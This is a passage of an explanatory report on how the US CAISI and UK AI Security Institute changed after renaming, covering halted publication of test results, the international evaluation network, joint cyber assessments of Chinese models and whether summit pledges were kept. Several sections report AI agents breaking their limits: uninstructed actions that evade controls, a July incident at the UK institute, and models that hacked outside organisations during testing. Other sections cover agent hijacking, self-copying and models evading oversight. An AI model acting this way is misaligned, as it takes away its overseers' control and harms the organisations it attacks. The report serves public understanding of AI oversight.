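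The order may explain the halt. If the NSA decides who may see the government's measurements of hacking ability, officials might not want a civilian office to publish its own. This is an inference, since the administration has given no public reason. Budd had already argued against secrecy. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential, but wrote that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

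The halt was not complete. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it no earlier than 17 July, since the published version gives Z.ai's market value on that date. That was more than five weeks after the Journal's article. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also came out in July. Either the order did not cover Chinese models or someone relaxed it for them. The order would have made little visible difference for American models, because the center had not been publishing those results.

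In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democrats asked more questions, mainly about how the government decides that a model is too dangerous. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used a rarely invoked power to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which it or others later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. It fully lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

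The senators asked what standards officials had applied, which agencies judge a model's risks, and what part the center plays alongside the NSA and CISA. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing. The center could not order such a suspension, but its parent department clearly could. The department can therefore take a model off the market because of a test result that the public never sees. The senators did not say in their letter whether the center had produced the result in this case.

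Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the administration had blocked the center's assessment reports and removed the documents about its testing agreements (Khanna, 2026). He also asked whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, as the Action Plan required, because it had reportedly stopped publishing the results.

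The published assessments support him on that last point. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when staff asked in Chinese, and with 7% in English. The assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such scores. But the V4 Pro assessment came out on 1 May, so the center had already dropped the subject from its reports before the reported order in June. That choice and the order may have had different causes. The Action Plan asked for publication only "as appropriate", so officials could keep the results private.

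### What the center still publishes

NIST's list of AI news shows no new model assessment between the joint one in July and late November. The center did publish new practices for handling incidents, less than three weeks before a November Associated Press article, carried by ABC News, said that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That statement is accurate for test results but too broad for guidance.

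On 24 November NIST published a draft of the center's practices for measuring uplift and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. Tests of uplift, such as the UK institute's virus-protocol trial, are slow and expensive, but they come closer than question sets to showing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Common practices would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

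The draft continues technical work on how to test AI. NIST sought comments until the end of March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers how to run and report automatically marked tests like those the center used on GLM-5.2. Another NIST document covers the statistics of such tests, and a third covers the monitoring of AI systems after deployment. The center also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before agencies purchase it.

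This guidance can improve everyone's tests, including companies' tests of their own models, but it cannot replace the missing results. A reader who knows how to measure uplift still doesn't know how much uplift the newest model provides.

On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 questions about procedures that could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhDs reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%.

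More worryingly, most models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale keeps the questions private to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders have to take its results largely on trust.

DualChem is as much the old institute's work as the new center's. The partnership began in February 2025, four months before Lutnick's announcement, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. Lutnick then included chemical weapons in his list of "demonstrable risks", so the project survived both name changes.

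### The October 2026 practices

The incident guidance was a bigger departure. The center wrote it with CISA and the NSA's own Super Intelligence Security Center, mainly for organisations that train or test capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

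| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit the damage and shut the activity down |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

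The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or keep humans in charge of the agent. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

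The definition excludes two kinds of misbehaviour that the center already studied: actions by agents that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions, and actions caused by a backdoor that a developer built in on purpose. The agencies count both as instructed. The definition covers agents that break their limits without anyone intending it, a case that Lutnick's six tasks did not mention. It can include American models and incidents that take place entirely inside the company that made the model.

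A control incident also differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident in that it is defined by its source, an AI system, rather than by its target, a computer system. One can lead to the other, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that moved money or operated machinery without permission would cause a control incident without any hacking. The NSA (2026) gave more familiar examples when it announced the guidance on 20 October, such as agents that get around network restrictions, copy out sensitive data or use a security flaw to gain access.

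The July incident at the UK institute would count as a control incident even though staff had not spelled out every prohibition, because the definition includes implicit rules. Several of the American recommendations address weaknesses that the incident exposed:

- Agents should have network access only to an approved list of destinations where possible.
- Instructions should state the limits of the task clearly.
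- Each run should use fresh infrastructure where possible, and agents should communicate only through approved channels.

Other recommendations are closer to the classic worry about loss of control. Companies should pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. They should be able to stop an agent quickly, and should design their security assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in it. Measures like these would be a first step toward preventing the self-copying and resistance to intervention that DSIT had described in 2023.

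In practice, loss of control has returned to the center's work, at least for the kinds of incidents that have already happened. NIST's page for the center still does not list loss of control among its tasks, but control incidents meet even the strictest reading of "demonstrable risks", since several companies had reported them by the time the guidance came out. A sceptical official can no longer dismiss this kind of case as speculation, as one could have in June 2025.

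The guidance covers the more extreme kind less fully. It treats an escaping agent as an incident to manage, which assumes that people will notice the escape and can shut the agent down. That assumption would be wrong for a system that hid its actions well enough or that people could no longer switch off. The center could investigate how close current models are to this by testing them for deception, self-copying or sabotage, as the UK institute does. It may be doing so under its agreements with developers, but it has published no results from such tests since June 2025. It also has no formal instruction to work on the subject, so a future director could drop it without contradicting the center's mandate.

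The practices are voluntary, so their effect depends on whether companies follow them. The last of the ten is for developers to share information about incidents publicly, though the center no longer shares its own test results publicly.

### The companies' pact

Three weeks before the agencies announced the practices, the White House had obtained a promise from the industry. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary pact. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, name the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

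1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

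The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The pact creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the pact was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

Neither account gives the center a role. It seems well suited to the third layer because it has experienced evaluators and sells nothing. But the companies can apparently choose their own auditor, and an auditor who depends on a client for work has a reason to be lenient. The center's agreements and the pact also cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the pact, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers whose testing agreements the center has announced.

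The center is more likely to influence the pact through its guidance. The October practices recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators, and they give companies a concrete reference for assessing their own controls. An auditor could ask, for instance, whether a company limits its agents' network access or has rehearsed an emergency shutdown. But someone would still have to check whether the companies had kept their commitments. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to the Associated Press.

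## Do the two institutes still work together and with others abroad?

The two institutes still cooperate, directly and through an international network of ten members, but most of their joint work is now about how to test AI. They last published a joint pre-release test of an American model in December 2024. Since they were renamed, they have published one joint assessment of a named model. It came out in July 2026 and covered a Chinese model that was already public.

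### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to create the network in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it there, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington research group. Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the first members, while Kenya joined without having signed.

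The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US Commerce and State Departments as hosts and the US institute as the first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists four priorities:

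- research on AI safety;
- best practices for testing models;
- common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results;
- wider participation and information sharing among countries.

Members also agreed that AI risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. Governments and philanthropies promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as fake images used for fraud or abuse. Even under Biden, the US government had a commercial reason to take part, since it hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

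### Three joint exercises

By October 2026 the network had published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published reports to work out what each member had done.

| Exercise | Leaders | Subject | Recorded US role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: general knowledge, invented answers, languages | Co-led; ran a test in 14 languages |
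| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages; hacking | Comments on the hacking analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, hacking | None |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the second exercise, does not name the US among the participants. The US role therefore seems to have shrunk by February 2025, when its institute lost its director and the White House kept the institute's staff away from the Paris summit. Lutnick's announcement came in June, too late to have caused this. The change of president is a more likely explanation. However, Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's.

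All three exercises were mainly about method. In the third and largest, members gave two AI agents about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the results were not the primary focus, and they do not name the models.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, compared with up to 99% in an earlier exercise with chatbots. The comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and questions. The two AI models that marked the agents' work disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases. They were usually too lenient, so automatic marking alone would have made the agents seem safer than they were.

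The members did not share the testing equally. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way does not give a country the means to evaluate AI on its own. Canada, which is much richer than Kenya, has no record of running models in any exercise either, so the division of work may reflect specialisation as much as a lack of resources.

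### A new name without "safety"

In early December 2025, the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and confirmed the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but does not identify who proposed the name. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

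The UK and the US had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, but Singapore, Canada and Australia each still had an "AI Safety Institute" in 2026, so the members' own names don't explain why the new name omits the word. "Measurement" suits NIST, which has traditionally specialized in it. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, but no member has confirmed this.

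The network's stated purpose also changed. Its *Mission statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety and wanted a common understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. A year later, the UK government described the aim as finding recognised ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do. Judging a model's risks requires knowing what it can do, but the new description no longer includes reducing those risks.

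The UK became the network's coordinator at the San Diego meeting, which CAISI hosted. The US remains a member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) justifies American participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It says CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests", which is close to the job Lutnick gave it abroad. It also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI got that name, so the administration was evidently willing to claim this part of Biden's policy as its own.

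### What the network has produced since

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions that the network published in February 2026. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and report enough detail for others to repeat it. They had not settled how much to reveal when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

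They met again in Seoul in July, alongside another research conference, with companies and civil society groups. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they showed one another testing tools, discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents and completed their first guidance document. The document is for third-party evaluators, who test models built by other organisations.

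The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends keeping the questions used to adjust prompts separate from those used for the final score. Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model does its best, and if they do this on the final questions, the score partly measures how well the prompts fit those questions. The network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, then splitting most of the rest, with 70–80% for adjusting prompts and 20–30% for the final score. It advises staff not to look at the final set until they have finished adjusting. It also recommends comparing automatic marking with human judgment on a sample, and reading transcripts for signs that a model cheated or realised it was being tested.

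The guidance covers a narrow range of tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, "propensity" tests (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Those methods supply much of the evidence on the most serious risks. Most of the UK institute's best-known recent work used one of them, including its simulated network attacks, sabotage tests and virus-protocol trial. The members plan to turn to agents next.

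American influence is easier to see in this guidance than in the later joint exercises. The members built on CAISI's draft practices for automated tests, so the center helped shape the common method even though it ran none of the network's 2025 tests. Three other members published short papers on open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for sensitive details such as jailbreaks and data on dangerous weapons. A month earlier, the Trump administration had reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its results on frontier models.

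The network now mainly shares methods. It has published no joint exercise since July 2025, and none of its three joint exercises tested an unreleased frontier model for help with chemical or biological weapons. Sharing methods is useful because small differences in procedure can change a score considerably, and two countries cannot compare results unless each knows how the other got them. But a government could adopt every recommendation and still learn nothing from the other members about the newest models.

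Some members test in pairs instead. Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart tested whether AI agents could complete 12 realistic tasks without leaking data, and found that an agent could finish its task correctly and still mishandle the data. The UK institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's institute, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security a month later.

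### Britain and the United States

The UK and US institutes made their own agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The joint reports on Claude and o1 followed that year. The institutes kept cooperating after both were renamed, but it became harder to tell which work was joint.

In September 2025 the center announced that it had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems. It described the work as done "in partnership with" the UK institute in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two separate projects:

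- **The US center** attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Staff found two new security flaws and combined them with agent hijacking. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.
- **The UK institute** spent months trying to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes and models without some of their guardrails. Staff produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities.

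This looks more like a division of labour than a joint test, which makes sense if each institute took the subject it was better equipped for. Both had some access before release, so early testing of American models continued after the renamings. But the public learned the details from the company, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in showing that its safeguards had improved.

The institutes have also worked on testing methods. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) explains how to check whether a test measured what it was supposed to. In its main example, a model did unexpectedly badly on hacking puzzles. The logs showed that it had sometimes declined to take key steps, so its low score partly reflected refusals. A search for words such as "sorry" missed some of these refusals because models refuse in many different ways. The network's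 guidance describes the paper as a joint work of the two institutes, but 12 of its 20 authors worked at the UK institute and one at the US center.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

The best example of the two countries testing a model together since 2025 is their assessment of Kimi K3. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights available by 27 July. The institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

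They used ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that the center had used on GLM-5.2, and The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the UK institute had used in earlier tests. Staff gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the network, each with the usual limit of 100 million tokens. As in the GLM-5.2 assessment, they tested the American models without system-level safeguards.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable models |
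|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws used to run any code the attacker likes | 0 of 41 | No figure | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | No figure | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leading American models and ahead of GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model for hacking in June. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, as the second row shows. That row matters most for the comparison with American models, because running arbitrary code lets an attacker take over the target.

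The overall estimate is less certain. Because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, staff ran only some of the tests and based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts could reflect a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. ExploitBench scores also vary between reports, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in the center's own assessment earlier that month. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire took the results to mean that Kimi K3 was probably about six months behind American models in cyber ability.

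Lutnick used the assessment to praise American industry, as he had done with the center's DeepSeek results in 2025. He posted that "CAISI's latest report" had found Kimi K3 "behind America's leading frontier AI models", and credited the country's innovators. He described the main finding accurately, and AISI summarised it in much the same way, but calling the assessment CAISI's report left out the British half of the work.

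His message was also the less useful one for anyone defending a computer network. Kimi K3 had taken over an entire simulated company network without human help, and its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of the attacks. The network was weakly defended and nobody was guarding it, but many real networks are not much better defended. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so other people can now run the model on their own machines. Khanna cited the same assessment in his August letter to Lutnick.

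The 2024 tests of Claude and o1 took place before the models launched and covered biology and software development as well as hacking. Kimi K3 was already public when staff tested it, and they tested only its cyber abilities. Neither AISI nor NIST has published a joint pre-release test of an American model since the UK institute changed its name in February 2025.

The reported American order to stop publishing may help explain the lack of joint reports since June 2026, because a joint report needs both sides' consent. The order cannot explain the lack of them in the 16 months before that. The institutes may still compare results privately, as their agreement allows. But they have not always had equal access to models, since the White House's September request kept new American ones from the British testers for 17 days.

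## Did the changes break pledges made at the AI summits?

Neither renaming broke the wording of a summit pledge, because no summit text requires a government to keep an AI institute or give it a particular name. The US came closest to breaking a pledge later, in February 2026, when it declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report* despite having resolved in Seoul to work with other countries on such reports. The US has also moved further than Britain from the pledges' purpose, because it publishes nothing about what its testers find in the newest American models.

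### What the governments promised

The pledges come from the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The next day, leaders from ten countries and the EU met the heads of AI companies to discuss tests of new models. The UK government, as chair, summarised their conclusions in *Safety Testing* (2023).

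In May 2024 the same group of governments adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they proposed the international network. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

The UK and the US took part in all five. The safety-testing text has weaker status than the others because it is a chair's statement, which is the host's account of a meeting and which participants don't sign.

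| Text | Institutes | Testing | Shared science | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None named; agenda includes "public sector capability" | Agenda includes tools for safety testing | "Resolve to support" a research network | Named as a source of substantial risk |
| Safety-testing statement | UK institute named as Britain's contribution | "Plan" to invest in testing | "Will plan" to share results | Absent |
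| Seoul Declaration | "Support" efforts to create or expand them | Absent | "Strive" to promote cooperation on research | Absent |
| Statement of Intent | "Commend" work to create or expand them | Joint evaluations among steps that "may" follow | "Intend to coordinate"; "shared ambition" for a network | Absent |
| Ministerial Statement | "Affirm the unique role" of institutes | "Recognize our increasing role" in promoting external tests | "Resolve to work together" on future risk reports | "Recognize" that models might evade oversight |

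None of these texts is a treaty. The governments set no ratification procedure and no penalty, and they avoided "shall", the usual verb for a legal duty. A country that ignores a pledge may lose credibility, but nobody can take it to court.

The verbs also differ in strength. A government that "resolves" to act has announced a decision, while one that "plans" or "intends" to act has stated its current intention. One that "supports", "commends" or "recognises" something has not promised any particular act. Many of the pledges are also conditional. In the safety-testing statement, governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and to share results only where they could do so safely, securely and appropriately.

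British press releases made some of the summit pledges sound firmer than they were. In May 2024 the UK government announced that the Seoul agreement "has committed nations" to work together to launch a network, though the leaders had stated only an ambition to develop one. The exaggeration did little harm, since the network now exists, but the summit texts are a fairer standard than the press releases for judging what the two governments did later.

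The wording that leaders agreed in Seoul allows for different names. They supported "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", which covers the AI Security Institute, CAISI and CAISSI. It would also cover a government that had a research programme but no institute. The safety-testing statement does use the UK institute's old name, but Britain still works with other countries through the renamed institute, as it promised in that statement.

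Rishi Sunak's government in Britain and Joe Biden's in the United States made the pledges, and both had also left office before either institute changed. A new government can drop a political commitment more easily than a treaty, though its partners might reasonably expect it to tell them if it does.

### What they adopted in New Delhi

A year after refusing to sign the Paris declaration, both countries endorsed the one from the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In total, 87 countries endorsed it, including China. The declaration contains no pledge on safety institutes, government testing of models or loss of control, and the word "safety" does not appear in it.

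The declaration's endorsers recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They noted that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" better remained important. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration included no concrete commitments.

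This language is very different from that used at Bletchley, where countries had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the endorsers described their work as complementing existing initiatives, so they did not withdraw the older pledges. Singapore, Canada and Australia endorsed the same text as the UK and US, even though they had kept "safety" in their institutes' names.

### The wording

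A government can fall short of a pledge by contradicting its words, by giving up the practical arrangement behind it, or by keeping that arrangement running in a way that defeats its purpose. It may fall short in one of these ways but not another.

Most of the wording in the summit pledges is too loose for either government to have contradicted it. Both still fund an institution that tests AI models, and both share testing methods and belong to the international network of AI safety institutes.

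Shared science is the exception. At Bletchley, countries "agreed to support" an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to another chair's statement, the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023). In Seoul, ministers resolved to jointly "advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". Leaders affirmed that they intended to promote a common scientific understanding through assessments such as the *International AI Safety Report*, as the Bletchley report was later titled.

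The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report carried the US Commerce Department's name. In February 2026 about 30 countries and international organisations, including the UK, China and the EU, backed the second edition, but the US did not. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

That feedback is a partial defence, since commenting on drafts arguably helps to "advance" a report. It is much harder to see how a government promotes a report it won't put its name to. The US could reply that leaders had affirmed only an intention, which a new president could change. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the contents or were simply avoiding international agreements.

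Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to a White House statement quoted by ABC News. The international report was meant partly to give governments the same evidence to argue from, which a national report cannot do, however good it is.

In one Seoul pledge, ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. That summit opened four days before Kyle renamed the UK institute and almost four months before Lutnick's announcement, so neither change could have caused a missed deadline. The definition of a "covered frontier model" that Budd described would also set a threshold, but American agencies are working on it alone and partly in secret.

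### The arrangement behind the words

In the safety-testing statement, the participants outlined a plan for each government to make sure outsiders tested the frontier models developed in its own country, before and after release. Each government would then share the results, where it safely could, with the countries where people would use the models.

American companies make most of the models that the two institutes have examined, so this plan put the heavier duty on the US. Britain would mainly have been a recipient, although the participants added that a country where people use a model is still responsible for protecting its own citizens. When the UK institute launched, Raimondo said the two bodies would work "in lockstep", according to the UK government.

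By late 2026 the arrangement had almost reversed. The US center tests American models and keeps the results private, while the UK institute tests models from several of the same companies and publishes some of the scores. People in other countries who want a government's assessment of a new American model therefore have to rely on the UK institute.

This reflects well on Britain, but it is a fragile substitute for the original plan because it depends on American consent. The UK institute had no early access for 17 days in September 2026. Britain lost little if American testers shared their own findings with it during that time, but otherwise the arrangement failed when Britain needed it.

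The ministers in Seoul were unusually specific about loss of control. They recognised that a model might escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without approval. They also noted the importance of "gathering further empirical data" on highly capable agents. The UK institute has published a lot of this data, including its report on the July 2026 incident. The US center has published useful advice on how companies should handle agents that break their limits, but no measurements of how often American models do so.

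### The stated purpose

In a press release on the Bletchley talks, the UK government presented government testing as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. The participants announced a "shared objective of supporting public trust in AI safety".

Secret tests can serve the first of these aims, as long as the officials who see a worrying result can act on it. They do much less for public trust, because people cannot see the results to judge them.

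Some critics think little has changed since 2023. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" goes too far, because the UK institute is a public body that designs its own tests, although companies still decide whether it sees a model before release. The federation's description is close to the truth for anyone who relies on what the US government publishes about American models.

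Jake Taylor, who established the US institute at NIST and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, makes a similar argument in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He says AI is improving faster than people's capacity to check it, and he wants consistent tests against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". His examples include disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside organisations during testing.

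The Associated Press article carried by ABC News compares AI safety with car safety. Researchers at the US road-safety agency crash vehicles into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. No AI institute has the power to prescribe national standards, but the UK institute does share some data with the public. Ministers and the prime minister have also used its findings in public.

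### The findings, pledge by pledge

"Kept" in this table means that a government's conduct fits both the wording of the pledge and the arrangement the participants had in mind. "Weakened" means that it fits the wording but falls noticeably short of that arrangement.

| Pledge | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Support safety institutes or similar bodies | Kept: more staff | Kept: center survives on a flat budget |
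| See that outsiders test frontier models | Kept: tests before and after release, some results public | Probably kept: over 40 evaluations, most of them unnamed |
| Share results with countries that use the models | Largely kept: publishes some, shares others with allies | Unknown: one joint assessment, of a Chinese model |
| Share methods and build a network | Kept: coordinates it | Kept: a member whose drafts shaped the common guidance |
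| Support joint reports on AI risk | Kept: provides the secretariat, backed the 2026 edition | Not kept: declined to back the 2026 edition |
| Propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Unaffected: target date came before the renaming | Unaffected: target date came before Lutnick's announcement |
| Study models that might evade oversight | Kept: its fastest-growing subject | Weakened: guidance, but no published tests |
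| Address bias and other harms to society | Weakened: bias excluded, other research continues | Weakened further: absent from the center's tasks |

The last row calls for caution. The Bletchley countries recognised that bias "needs to be addressed", along with privacy, fairness, human rights and several other matters, but they never promised a specific action on bias.

### The case that the changes broke the pledges

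A critic can make a serious case that the changes broke the pledges. On this view, governments promised in 2023 and 2024 to treat AI risk as a shared problem that affected society as well as security. The US then gave its center a duty to defend national interests by resisting foreign regulation, and the UK barred its institute from working on bias, one of AI's effects on society. The US center has also stopped publishing most of its assessments.

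**Foreign regulation.** The duty on foreign regulation that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the center is in tension with two summit texts. At Bletchley, countries put "building respective risk-based policies" on their common agenda, and in Seoul, leaders advocated governance frameworks that foster safe AI. If the center lobbies against such policies, it is opposing something the US endorsed.

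But the Bletchley countries also recognised the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and accepted that national approaches might differ. A government can oppose another country's rule as unnecessary, as governments often do, without contradicting any of this. There would be a real conflict if the center opposed a foreign law that required outside tests of frontier models, because the US had said in two summit texts that such tests were part of a government's role. The center's model assessments and testing guidance contain no objection to such laws. Outsiders cannot check what its staff tell foreign officials in private.

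**Bias.** In the safety-testing statement, participants agreed that tests should cover abilities that may cause "significant societal harms". Britain offered its new institute, whose remit then included bias, for this work. It withdrew part of that offer when Kyle ruled bias out 15 months later.

Still, it withdrew only a small part. The participants did not name bias as a subject for tests, and the institute still studies persuasion, emotional dependence and misleading answers, all of which can harm society. The Bletchley countries also did not give any particular body responsibility for bias, so Kyle was free to leave it to the rest of his department, even if the department was doing little about it.

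The gap is wider in the US, though it has attracted less attention than Kyle's explicit exclusion. None of the center's six tasks covers harm to society, except perhaps the search for foreign influence in adversaries' systems. Under the Bletchley plan, the country where companies develop a model should see that it is tested, and most of these models are developed in the US.

The halt in publication is the most damaging of the three facts. The Statement of Intent affirmed the importance of cooperation "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The Ministerial Statement recognised the signatories' role in promoting "credible external evaluations", and it is hard for people to find an evaluation credible if they never see it.

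According to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, national cyber director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the order to stop. He was also one of the two people Budd asked to reverse it.

Withholding test results doesn't break the wording of the pledge, because no government promised to publish them. Governments pledged only to share results with each other, and only where sharing was safe and appropriate. The Statement of Intent lists information about models among the steps that cooperation "may include". A careful government might keep back a detailed account of how well a model can attack browsers. But withholding results still goes against the pledge's purpose, because the center could publish the names of the models it has tested, the dates and the broad conclusions without helping any attacker. The UK institute already publishes much more than that.

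### The case for continuity

The record looks much better when compared with November 2023, when both institutes were new. Three years and several name changes later, both governments still examine unreleased models. The US center has testing agreements with five developers, up from two in 2024, and ten members still run a network to agree on methods. Someone who cared more about the work than the label could conclude that the governments kept their promises despite removing "safety" from the names.

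Technical work has also continued in both countries. In October 2026, the UK institute published guidance on gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). In July, NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The center at NIST released a draft on measuring uplift in November.

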